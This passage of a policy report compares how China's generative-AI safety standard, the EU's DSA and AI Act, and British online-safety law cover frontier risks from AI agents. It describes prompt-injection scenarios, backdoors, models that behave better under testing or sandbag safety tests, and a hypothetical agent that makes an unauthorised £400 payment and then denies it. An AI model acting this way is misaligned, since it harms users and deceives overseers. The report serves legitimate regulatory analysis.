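The appendix's title limits its list of 31 risks to those of "training data and generated content", and the pass rate measures how many sampled answers are free of them. A few of the risks could also describe conduct. For example, an agent might endanger someone's health or take part in unfair competition without writing anything offensive. In this test, however, endangering someone's health means giving an answer that could do so.

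TC260-003 made Appendix A compulsory, while the national standard includes it "for reference". The change makes little difference to the test, because the main text still requires a pass rate of at least 90 percent and uses the same 31 risks to define a pass.

### The test

The company must first build its own library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks to core values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums account for 2,500 keywords, and the company chooses the rest. It must update the library at least once a week.

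It also writes three question banks and must update them at least monthly. The banks must cover every language the service supports and every form of content it generates, such as text, images, audio and video.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum per topic | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups; 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for people to check; 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
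| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The two smaller question banks test whether a model refuses too little or too much. A model could avoid saying anything illegal by refusing every sensitive question, so the company must also show that the model answers legitimate ones. These cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model may answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. The makers of a specialised model may leave out subjects outside its field, but must then test that it refuses questions about them.

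In the main bank, the minimums for individual risks come to 1,130 questions:

- 17 risks × 50 questions = 850
- 14 risks × 20 questions = 280

Three quarters of these questions concern core values or discrimination, and none has to concern an action that the system takes. The company chooses the topics of the remaining 870 questions and could use some to test an agent with access to tools. Even then, a failure would lower the pass rate only if the agent's answer contained one of the 31 risks. An agent that deleted the wrong folder could therefore pass if its description of what it had done contained none of those risks.

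The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 about terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that answered all of those unacceptably but made no other mistakes would still score about 97.5 percent. The refusal test makes this less likely, but it too has only an overall pass mark. Overall averages are also poorly suited to finding rare failures.

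The 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot rely on a filter to catch bad answers afterwards. This makes the test stricter than it looks and may help explain why the pass mark is not higher.

The checks on training data use the same list of risks. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its material contains illegal or unhealthy information, which mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

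### What the standard covers besides content

Some of the other requirements resemble content moderation on social networks. The company must handle complaints, employ monitoring staff and announce when it will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the national standard lets the company choose it.

Other requirements concern the security of the model itself. The company must regularly inspect it for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears. This is the closest the standard comes to a search for deception, because a model with a backdoor can behave well throughout an ordinary test. But the standard doesn't require a company to look for deception that a model may learn without anyone planting it.

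The company must also monitor inputs for attacks, including injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will process. For example, an email could contain a hidden instruction for an agent to forward the user's whole inbox. Catching that instruction would prevent one kind of unauthorised action, but it would not help where no attacker is involved, as with the deleted syllabus.

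Several other requirements could limit the damage from a misbehaving model. Companies must audit their code, keep training computers separate from those that serve users, prepare emergency measures and have a procedure for repeating the assessment after major updates. The standard does not define "emergency measures", so the term could include a way to shut a model down.

The requirement on sensitive uses has the most potential to cover agents. A company whose service is used in critical infrastructure, public security, medicine, finance or automatic control must have protections that suit the level of risk. Automatic control includes software that operates industrial machinery. If a model controlled the valves at a water plant, suitable protections might well include limits on which valves it could open without a person's approval.

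However, Appendix A lists only two risks for these services, inaccurate content and unhelpful content. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each, or 40 across all the sensitive uses. Neither risk covers opening a valve without permission. The clause on protections could still cover it, but assessors check that clause by looking at whether the company's safety plans include suitable measures. Appendix B doesn't require them to test whether the measures work.

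### The frontier risks that TC260 removed

The 2024 technical document, TC260-003, did mention several frontier risks. Chapter 4 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Those few lines at least partly covered four of the seven risks on the checklist: weapons, offensive cyber capability, deception and loss of control.

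But the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could report that it had fully met the requirements without testing for any of these risks.

Three months later, TC260 dropped the passage from its draft of the national standard. The new overview, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), describes the document as a baseline for the main problems that AI services "currently face" and doesn't explain the change. AI Safety in China reports that the final version didn't restore the passage, and interprets the standard as covering risks from today's deployed models rather than emerging ones.

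The committee knew about the omitted risks, because it had listed them only months before. Some of its contributors also had relevant expertise. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among the drafters of TC260-003. Fudan also helped to draft the national standard, which does not check whether models behave more safely when they recognise a test. At about the time the standard came out, Fudan researchers published a study of this behaviour and found that more capable models showed it more often.

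The committee may have thought such risks belonged in a different kind of document. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, for example, has its own taxonomy of risks and recommends "establishing an AI safety assessment system", as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes.

### How the standard compares with the checklist

The answer test and the rest of the standard need separate grades (*named*, *reachable* or *excluded*), because the test covers only content while some other clauses are much broader.

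| Risk | Answer test | Rest of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Reachable, as prohibited content | Reachable, through the general duty to show that uses are safe |
| Offensive cyber capability | Reachable for harmful code or advice; excluded for attacks the model carries out | Reachable, through the same general duty |
| Large-scale manipulation | Reachable, as false information or incitement | Reachable, through the same general duty |
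| Unauthorised autonomous action | Excluded | Reachable, mainly through protections for sensitive uses |
| Deception | Reachable only as false or inaccurate content | Reachable, through the duty to reduce errors and, for planted behaviour, backdoor checks |
| Loss of control | Excluded | Reachable, through emergency measures and protections for sensitive uses |
| Interaction among many agents | Excluded | Barely reachable, through the general duty to show that uses are safe |

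The general duty in the table comes from a clause requiring companies to demonstrate that generative AI is necessary, suitable and safe in each field where they offer it. An official could use that clause to demand evidence about almost any risk. But the assessment method only involves checking that the company's documents give a sufficient justification, so a company could probably satisfy the clause without ever mentioning loss of control.

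Of the risks missing from the assessment's list, large-scale manipulation comes closest to being included. The regime exists largely because officials worry about services that can sway public opinion, and the list includes false information and several kinds of incitement. But the test evaluates one answer at a time, so a persuasion campaign could consist of thousands of true and lawful messages that would each pass.

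The grade for deception depends on who is misled. If an agent falsely tells a user that it has saved a file, an official could treat the statement as an error that the company should reduce. But the standard has no equivalent of the EU Code's measures against models that deliberately underperform in tests, and companies do not have to submit step-by-step records of what an agent did.

These grades apply only to services for the public. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and the standard defines a generative AI service similarly. The assessment therefore covers none of the seven risks when a company uses a model only for its own research. The assessment takes place before the public gets access, but the Chinese filing system has no counterpart to SB 53's duties on internal use.

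## What must OpenAI assess in ChatGPT under the EU's platform law?

By January 2027, OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's "systemic risks" under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA lists four kinds: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to health and well-being. Unlike China's standard, which sets how many questions a company must put to its model and how many answers must be acceptable, the DSA prescribes no test. Its wording is general enough that all seven risks on the checklist could fall under it in some circumstances, but it does not mention unauthorised action or deception by an AI system, or loss of control. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty to assess extends to the parts of ChatGPT where those risks would arise.

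### The designation

A service with more than 45 million EU users comes under the DSA's strictest duties once the European Commission formally designates it. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms, according to its announcement *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (full press release IP/26/1772). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

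OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users for the six months to 31 March 2026, up from 120.4 million six months earlier. According to Search Engine Journal, the latest figure covers only ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT's total audience is larger, because the count excludes people who use it without triggering a search.

The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the first assessment is due by then. OpenAI therefore did not have to finish one by early December 2026, and it does not appear to have published one. The public will probably wait much longer to see it, possibly until 2028, because Article 42 of the DSA lets a company withhold its assessment until three months after it receives its yearly independent audit report.

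### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The case for designating ChatGPT depends largely on the phrase "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a chatbot which reads several web pages and writes a summary does the same job as a page of links. They also point to recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes such a chatbot as a way of providing a search engine. Being blocked by some websites does not disqualify ChatGPT, because Google also indexes only a fraction of the web.

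Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi reached the same conclusion in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), partly from the Commission's past practice. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, it decided who counted as the "provider" by looking at substance over formal labels. They expected the Commission to treat search the same way.

Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even when it is offline. Training compresses much of the web into the model's parameters, and the model then retrieves facts from them, somewhat as a search engine retrieves pages from an index. This argument is much weaker, because the DSA counts a search engine's users by their exposure to indexed information. They concede that this may be a problem for answers the model gives from its parameters.

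Their argument that ChatGPT is also a platform relies mainly on its custom chatbots, because users can publish these for any registered user to find. The Commission did not label ChatGPT a platform. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI might have welcomed the label, because platforms have a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users upload, and it might have implied that a model's answers were third-party content.

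In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, questions whether a company whose chatbot composes its own material is neutral enough to count as an intermediary. The phrase "any format" in the definition is a partial answer to this objection. It is up to the courts to decide whether the phrase covers an answer that draws on no website, and as of February 2026 none had interpreted the definition for generative AI.

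### Search, chat and agents

In its press release, the European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. It did not explain how much of the service OpenAI must assess, and by 4 September it had not published the text of the decision.

On a narrow reading, the duties apply only to ChatGPT's search function. The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names would be covered but a conversation about whom to vote for might not be. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative design, fall outside the strongest obligations. In a notice, the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR) likewise warns that labelling ChatGPT a search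 engine leaves many of its core functions uncovered.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) take the broader reading in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They observe that the decision does not appear to divide ChatGPT by function. They also note that a company must assess its service's "related systems" as well as the service, and that the chat function could well be one. They compare the decision with the one on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. That comparison seems to support the narrower reading, since it shows that one app can contain a function outside the designation. The press release supports their reading better, because in it the Commission asserted investigative powers over the functionalities behind the designated services and "where applicable, any related system".

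The model that writes ChatGPT's search answers is surely a related system on either reading, because there would be no answers without it. OpenAI would then have to consider, for instance, how often the model invents facts when it summarises a page about a vaccine. Agents are harder to classify. Lorente and Gardhouse describe OpenAI's ambition to turn ChatGPT into something like an operating system, in which agents use tools, log in to accounts and make payments. An agent that compares flights on twenty websites is searching in the ordinary sense. Several of the known incidents happened in folders and inboxes, but an agent that tidies a folder or works through an inbox is not searching. OpenAI would have to assess it only if the Commission treated the agent function as a related system or as part of the service.

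### What Article 34 requires

Article 34 obliges a designated company to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design or functioning of its service and related systems, or from the way people use it. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text. The assessment must include:

- the spread of illegal content through the service
- actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
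- actual or foreseeable harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- actual or foreseeable harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

OpenAI must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. It must also consider how five features affect the risks: its recommender and other algorithmic systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and use of data. A social network has all five. For ChatGPT, the phrase "any other relevant algorithmic system" in the first item would have to cover nearly everything that distinguishes an AI model from a feed of posts. Article 34 also requires OpenAI to examine deliberate manipulation of the service, including by automated means.

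OpenAI must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before it deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified". The second requirement matters more for an AI company than for most platforms, because a single update can give a chatbot the ability to send email or spend money. But the requirement refers to risks that the company has identified under Article 34. If OpenAI's yearly assessment omitted unauthorised actions, its lawyers could argue that giving an agent access to bank accounts had no critical impact on any identified risk. The Commission could reply that the company should have identified the risk, but it would have to win that argument before it could rely on the requirement.

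Article 35 requires mitigation that is reasonable, proportionate and effective. Its examples include changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, adjusting content moderation and labelling deepfakes. A company could limit what an agent may do without a person's approval and count this as a design change. Unlike the AI Act's Code of Practice, Article 35 does not require a company to define a level of risk at which it must hold the product back.

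Platforms have already been through this process, with thin results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first assessments and audits largely failed to consider how a platform's design contributes to risk, and were vague about the data and methods behind their conclusions. National regulators and the Commission publish a yearly overview of these risks through the European Board for Digital Services. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first overview, calls it largely a "descriptive compilation". If companies wrote little about the design of news feeds, which legislators had firmly in mind when they wrote the DSA, OpenAI could easily write little about agents.

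### Article 34 and the seven frontier risks

Article 34 is worded broadly. The company must assess "any" systemic risks, and these "shall include" the four categories, so the categories look like a minimum. The DSA also does not define systemic risk, as the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) points out. A risk must still come from the designated service and be large enough to affect society. A fault that deleted one folder would not qualify, but it might if it deleted folders for a hundred thousand users.

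The grades below assume that the duty covers the part of ChatGPT where the risk arises.

| Risk | Grade | Most likely basis in Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Reachable | Public security; illegal content, if the instructions are themselves unlawful |
| Offensive cyber capability | Reachable | Public security and data protection |
| Large-scale manipulation | Named for elections and civic discourse; otherwise reachable | Harm to civic discourse and elections, whatever causes it |
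| Unauthorised autonomous action | Reachable | Consumer protection, privacy or public security, if the harm is widespread |
| Deception | Reachable if it misleads users; barely reachable if it misleads OpenAI | Consumer protection; public security |
| Loss of control | Reachable | Public security, if people outside OpenAI could be harmed |
| Interaction among many agents | Reachable | Public security; automated manipulation of the service |

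Much of this depends on the category of "public security". Lorente and Gardhouse use it for phishing, evading surveillance and designing biological threats, where a user persuades ChatGPT to write text. It could also cover some things an agent does by itself. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a popular web page that makes visiting ChatGPT agents forward their users' documents. That harm would come from the functioning of the service and affect privacy on a large scale, so the Commission could expect OpenAI to have assessed it on a plain reading of the law.

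The wording fits less well as the outward harm becomes smaller. If an agent kept working for a few minutes after its user told it to stop, and nothing was lost, that would be a warning about control but not a negative effect in any of the four categories. OpenAI would have to assess the behaviour only because it could foreshadow something worse. That is a reasonable argument, since "foreseeable" effects count, but a company could disagree in good faith.

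A similar problem arises if a model deliberately does badly on OpenAI's own safety tests. OpenAI is misled, but no user is worse off yet. The Commission would have to argue that a concealed ability is a foreseeable threat to public security and that a company cannot assess this threat without checking whether its tests are reliable.

Article 34 does not cover a model that OpenAI uses only for its own research, because the model is not part of a service in the Union. ChatGPT's designation also does not cover an agent that another company builds on an OpenAI model and sells under its own name. All seven risks are therefore *excluded* in both cases.

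Designation allows vetted researchers to request data from OpenAI if their work helps to detect or understand systemic risks. The recitals in the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, give numbers of views, reactions, shares and comments as examples of such data, all of which record how content spreads. The article on data access does not rule out requests for logs of what ChatGPT's agents did. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention an early, more conventional use of the article by the group AlgorithmWatch, which is investigating whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

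Article 34's list of risks excludes very little, and the definition of the service is the main limit on its reach. But broad wording does not ensure that people examine every risk it covers. Even Lorente and Gardhouse, who want the DSA to cover as much of ChatGPT as possible, fill the four categories almost entirely with harms from what the chatbot writes, such as biased answers, bad medical advice and encouragement of delusions.

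### The Grok investigation

The Commission has already applied Article 34 to Grok, an AI product hosted on the social network X, which is a designated platform. It opened a formal investigation into Grok's sexualised fake images on 26 January 2026 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* describes two possible failures under investigation. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to well-being. The Commission said that these risks "seem to have materialised". X may also have failed to send the Commission a separate risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact on its risks. If proven, these failures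 would infringe Articles 34, 35 and 42, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, though the opening of proceedings does not prejudge the outcome.

The allegation about assessment before deployment is the more useful precedent for other AI risks. If X added a critical function without assessing it first, it broke the law on the day of the launch, whether or not anyone later made an illegal image. The same reasoning would apply to a company that gave its chatbot control of users' email accounts without an assessment, if the Commission could show a critical impact on an identified risk. The Commission could therefore enforce the duty before any harm occurred, though in Grok's case it opened its investigation only after the images had spread.

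The case is partly about a capability. The Commission is examining a function that X switched on and whether X considered the consequences, which goes well beyond asking how fast X removed particular posts. Yet every harm in the Commission's notice results from images, and each appears almost word for word in Article 34. The case is good evidence that the DSA covers an AI system's ability to make harmful content, but it provides no evidence about whether the DSA covers an ability to do harm by other means.

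Meanwhile, EU legislators dealt with the same abuse through the AI Act. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects the reasons given for a 2026 regulation amending that Act, describes a new ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. This ban, too, defines the prohibited system by the material it produces. It applies to a provider whose system is intended to make such material, or foreseeably and reproducibly does so without adequate safeguards. It does not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capability.

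By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have issued preliminary findings or a decision on Grok. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi estimate that DSA investigations usually take 18 to 24 months, which would mean a result between July 2027 and January 2028. OpenAI will therefore probably have to complete its first assessment before the Commission rules on what X should have done.

### What the AI Act requires of the model underneath

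The DSA regulates ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Act regulates the model behind it, if that model is among the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks in the AI Act's sense, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. By signing the Code of Practice, OpenAI committed to covering loss of control in every assessment.

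| | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | ChatGPT and its related systems | The model, in whatever product it runs |
| Trigger | 45 million monthly EU users, then designation | High-impact capabilities |
| Risks | Four broad categories | Large-scale risks from those capabilities |
| Testing | Left to the company | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
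| Incidents | No general duty to report them | Serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly audit, published assessment, data for researchers | Mainly reports to the AI Office |

Article 55 addresses autonomous action, deception and loss of control better than Article 34 does. Its duties cover the model in every product, including agents that other companies build, and it requires tests that could reveal what the model tends to do. It would also apply to a company with a dangerous model and only a million users, which would have no duties under Article 34.

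The DSA also has advantages. Bassini notes that it allows the Commission to require changes in the application, such as an emergency mechanism for a user in immediate danger. It also covers harms that the AI Act's systemic-risk rules tend to miss. According to The Next Web, Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance for AI developers is more concerned with "so-called existential risks" than with fundamental rights. A teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot may not be a systemic risk under the AI Act, and if ChatGPT's designation is read narrowly, the DSA's strictest duties would not clearly cover it either.

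### Recital 118 and the overlap between the two laws

OpenAI is responsible for both the service and the model, so it could face two assessments of much the same technology. The AI Act addresses this overlap in one of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for its provisions. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*, AI models embedded in a designated platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk-management framework. The AI Act's corresponding obligations "should be presumed to be fulfilled" as a result, unless "significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA "emerge and are identified in such models".

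A company that had properly assessed a model's effect on elections under the DSA could argue that it need not do so again under the AI Act. But the presumption applies only to the extent that the model is embedded in the designated service, so it would not cover the same model in another company's product. It also applies only to "corresponding" obligations. Article 34 contains nothing that corresponds to adversarial testing, reporting incidents or protecting the model against theft, so OpenAI would presumably still have to do all three.

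Because of this exception, a broad reading of the DSA could leave frontier risks with weaker supervision than a narrow one. If "public security" in Article 34 includes loss of control, the DSA covers that risk, and the presumption could relieve OpenAI of the more exacting assessment under the AI Act. If Article 34 does not cover loss of control, the exception applies and the AI Act's duties remain in full. The exception also requires that someone has identified the risk in the model, and model evaluations under the AI Act are the most likely way to do that. A company that relied on the presumption to skip those evaluations might never find the evidence needed to rebut it.

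Recital 118 is not binding on its own and cannot cancel a duty that an article imposes. Courts and regulators do use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, so the Commission might cite this one as a reason to accept a DSA assessment as partial proof of compliance. But Article 55 applies to every developer of a model with systemic risk. It describes how codes of practice and technical standards can help a developer show compliance, and it does not mention DSA assessments. OpenAI would have a weak defence if it evaluated no models and relied on recital 118 alone.

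Recital 32 of the 2026 regulation amending the AI Act makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for AI systems that are embedded in a designated service or themselves qualify as one. This wording fits ChatGPT better than recital 118 of the original Act does, because the Commission designated the chatbot itself. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The officials who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion, including on any risk assessment made under the AI Act.

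The order matters because a content law now comes first for the most widely used chatbot in Europe. If OpenAI's DSA assessment discusses illegal answers, elections and teenagers' mental health but ignores what its agents do, the officials who read it will have to notice the omission themselves. Under Recital 32, the Commission may also use information it obtains under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the AI Office learned from a model report that an agent had repeatedly ignored its users' instructions, the officials supervising ChatGPT under the DSA would need OpenAI's consent to use that report against the company.

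## What do online safety rules in Britain, Australia and India ask about AI?

Britain, Australia and India also regulate AI partly through online content laws, which mostly concern the material a service might produce or spread. Britain also requires some companies to assess whether people could use their service to commit a crime. Australia's rules cover more AI services than Britain's but fewer kinds of harm. India's binding rules focus on labelling and removing deepfakes and do not require a general risk assessment.

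One example shows how each regime handles an agent's actions. Suppose an agent has access to a user's email, shopping accounts and bank card. The user asks it to compare air fares, and it buys a £400 ticket without permission. When the user asks about the charge, the agent says it made no payment. The bank statement and the agent's log would show the payment, but someone who read only the conversation would see nothing wrong.

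### Which AI services the British Act covers

Britain's Online Safety Act covers an AI service only if it is a user-to-user, search or pornography service. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself and not with other users, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

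An agent that compares fares on several airline sites is therefore probably a search service. One that works only in one person's inbox and bank account could do more damage but is probably unregulated, since the definitions don't depend on whether an agent can spend a user's money.

Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*, reported that Ofcom saw ChatGPT and similar chatbots as a grey area. In 2026, Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images that Grok had created, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). RPC quotes Ofcom's explanation that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope".

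### What a British company must assess

A user-to-user or search service must assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) groups more than 130 "priority" offences into 18 kinds of illegal content:

- **Sexual offences:** child sexual exploitation and abuse, intimate image abuse, extreme pornography, sexual exploitation of adults, and cyberflashing
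- **Threats and abuse:** terrorism, hate, harassment and stalking, controlling or coercive behaviour, and encouraging suicide or serious self-harm
- **Illegal trade and money:** human trafficking, unlawful immigration, fraud, proceeds of crime, drugs, and weapons
- **Other offences:** foreign interference and animal cruelty

The company must also consider other illegal content. Separate duties protect children from material that is legal but harmful to them.

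Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) sets out the assessment in four steps. First, the company goes through the kinds of illegal content and consults Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which link features of a service to particular harms. Second, it estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be, and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. Third, it chooses safety measures from Ofcom's codes or uses its own alternatives, and records its decisions. Fourth, it reports the results to its managers, monitors whether the measures work, and keeps the assessment up to date.

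In the second step, every covered company must consider the risk that users will *encounter* each kind of illegal content. The Act defines encountering content as reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it. Only user-to-user services must also consider the risk that someone will use the service to *commit or facilitate* a priority offence. This second requirement is more useful for assessing agents because it concerns what people do with a service as well as what they see on it, but it doesn't apply to agents that count as search services.

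### The unauthorised payment under the British rules

If the agent that bought the ticket is part of a search service, its maker must consider whether users might encounter illegal content in or through search results. A plane ticket is not illegal content, and the agent's false answer probably isn't either, because section 59 of the Act defines illegal content as content that "amounts to a relevant offence". A false statement about money can be fraud, but only if a person is dishonest, and in this example neither the user nor the company meant to deceive anyone.

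A user-to-user service would have to consider fraud more broadly. Suppose a criminal hid an instruction in an airline's customer reviews, and it made the agent pay the criminal. The criminal would have used the service to commit fraud, so the company should have assessed that risk. But if the agent buys a ticket through its own error, nobody has committed fraud. The assessment can therefore include or exclude the same payment function, depending on whether a criminal was involved.

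Ofcom also defines harm narrowly, using "illegal harm" to mean psychological or physical harm. Fraud is on the list, and its victims may suffer great distress, but lost money alone does not meet the definition.

The company might still learn of the payment through complaints, especially if many users reported unexplained charges. Ofcom expects every company to consider user complaints, data about its users and any other relevant information it already holds. If that is not enough for an accurate assessment, the company should consider further evidence, such as product tests (which might reproduce the payment fault), advice from independent experts or an outside audit. But the company would be gathering this evidence to rate its risk of fraud and 17 other kinds of illegal content, so once it had established that no criminal was involved, it could properly leave the charges out of its assessment.

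The timing of the assessment is another weakness. A company has three months after starting a new service to complete its first assessment, so a new agent could spend users' money for weeks before anyone had to consider the risks. The rule for existing services is stricter, because a company must reassess the risks before making any significant change to a service's design or operation. A company would probably have to do this before letting a covered chatbot make payments, though it would assess the chatbot against the same list of offences.

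Few outsiders would see a company's assessment. Companies in Ofcom's categories 1 and 2A must send Ofcom their assessment records and publish a summary. Other companies need to hand over their records only if Ofcom requests them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for an inadequate assessment.

The grades below assume that the Act covers the service. All seven risks are *excluded* for a standalone agent outside the three categories, and for a model that a developer uses only internally.

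| Risk | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Reachable | Terrorism and weapons offences |
| Offensive cyber capability | Reachable where someone commits an offence; otherwise excluded | Fraud or other illegal content |
| Large-scale manipulation | Named for foreign interference; otherwise reachable only through another offence | Persuasion is usually lawful |
| Unauthorised autonomous action | Reachable on user-to-user services if it helps someone commit a priority offence; otherwise excluded | The assessment concerns people's offences |
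| Deception | Reachable as fraud; excluded if the system misleads its developer | No offence in misleading a safety test |
| Loss of control | Excluded | Matters only where it makes illegal content or a priority offence more likely |
| Interaction among many agents | Reachable only as a means of committing an offence | No separate category |

### What the Crime and Policing Act 2026 added

Parliament has given ministers a way to bring standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce risks of harm to individuals from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that content is only a small part of the service.

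This definition would cover almost any agent that people reach over the internet. Ministers could apply the existing duties on risk assessment and safety, or similar ones, and extend the rules on fraudulent advertisements and on reporting child abuse material. They could also regulate services based abroad, exempt some kinds of AI service, and give Ofcom the same powers to demand information and impose penalties that it has over platforms.

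The wording on priority offences matters most for agents. It would let ministers require every AI service to assess how people might use it to commit crimes, a duty that only user-to-user services have now. A company whose agent can make payments would then have to consider how a fraudster might exploit it, even if the agent were a standalone product.

Two limits on this power affect the £400 ticket. The regulations cannot change the Act's definition of harm, so financial loss alone would not count. They must also concern illegal content or priority offences, and an agent's mistake is usually neither. So ministers could not use the power to create a general duty to check whether an agent does things its user never authorised.

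Baroness Kidron criticised an earlier version of the power in the House of Lords in March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot, did not address harms to children and dealt explicitly only with illegal material. A child entrapped by a chatbot would have nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police "do not recognise a chatbot as a person". The enacted section defines an AI service but still focuses on illegality. The point about the police also applies to the payment, since a regime based on offences will be hard to apply when there is no offender.

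The 2026 Act also created criminal offences that apply directly to AI tools. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes offences of making, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse material, and of making or supplying "nudification" tools. According to the government's factsheet, the first offence applies to AI models optimised to produce such material. Prosecutors would not have to wait for an image to spread. However, the law still defines the forbidden tool by the images it makes, as the EU's new ban does.

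On 8 December 2026, the government began a consultation on how to use its power. It will run until 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom and want views on how, rather than whether, to close the gap. The risks they have in mind include child sexual abuse material, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide.

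DCMS says the consultation covers agents, or "tools that act on a user's behalf", whereas Ofcom's explainer a year earlier discussed only chatbots and what they generate. But the department describes the future duty as assessing the risk that a service "produces illegal content". If the regulations follow that description, they could apply to agents without covering most of what makes them different from chatbots. Ofcom's recent research has also concentrated on conversation. *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper it published in November, examines how people in Britain engage with AI companions.

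### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour that escapes human control, including unauthorised actions. It could give an agent a dummy bank account and a shopping task, then compare the agent's report with the record of payments. Of the British bodies described here, it would be the most likely to discover that a model tends to spend money without permission and then deny it.

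But the Institute has no statutory power to compel developers, so it relies on companies agreeing to provide unreleased models for testing. A company could refuse access, offer it for too short a time or release the model before the tests finished, and the Institute could not fine the company or delay the release. No law obliges a developer to fix a fault that the Institute finds.

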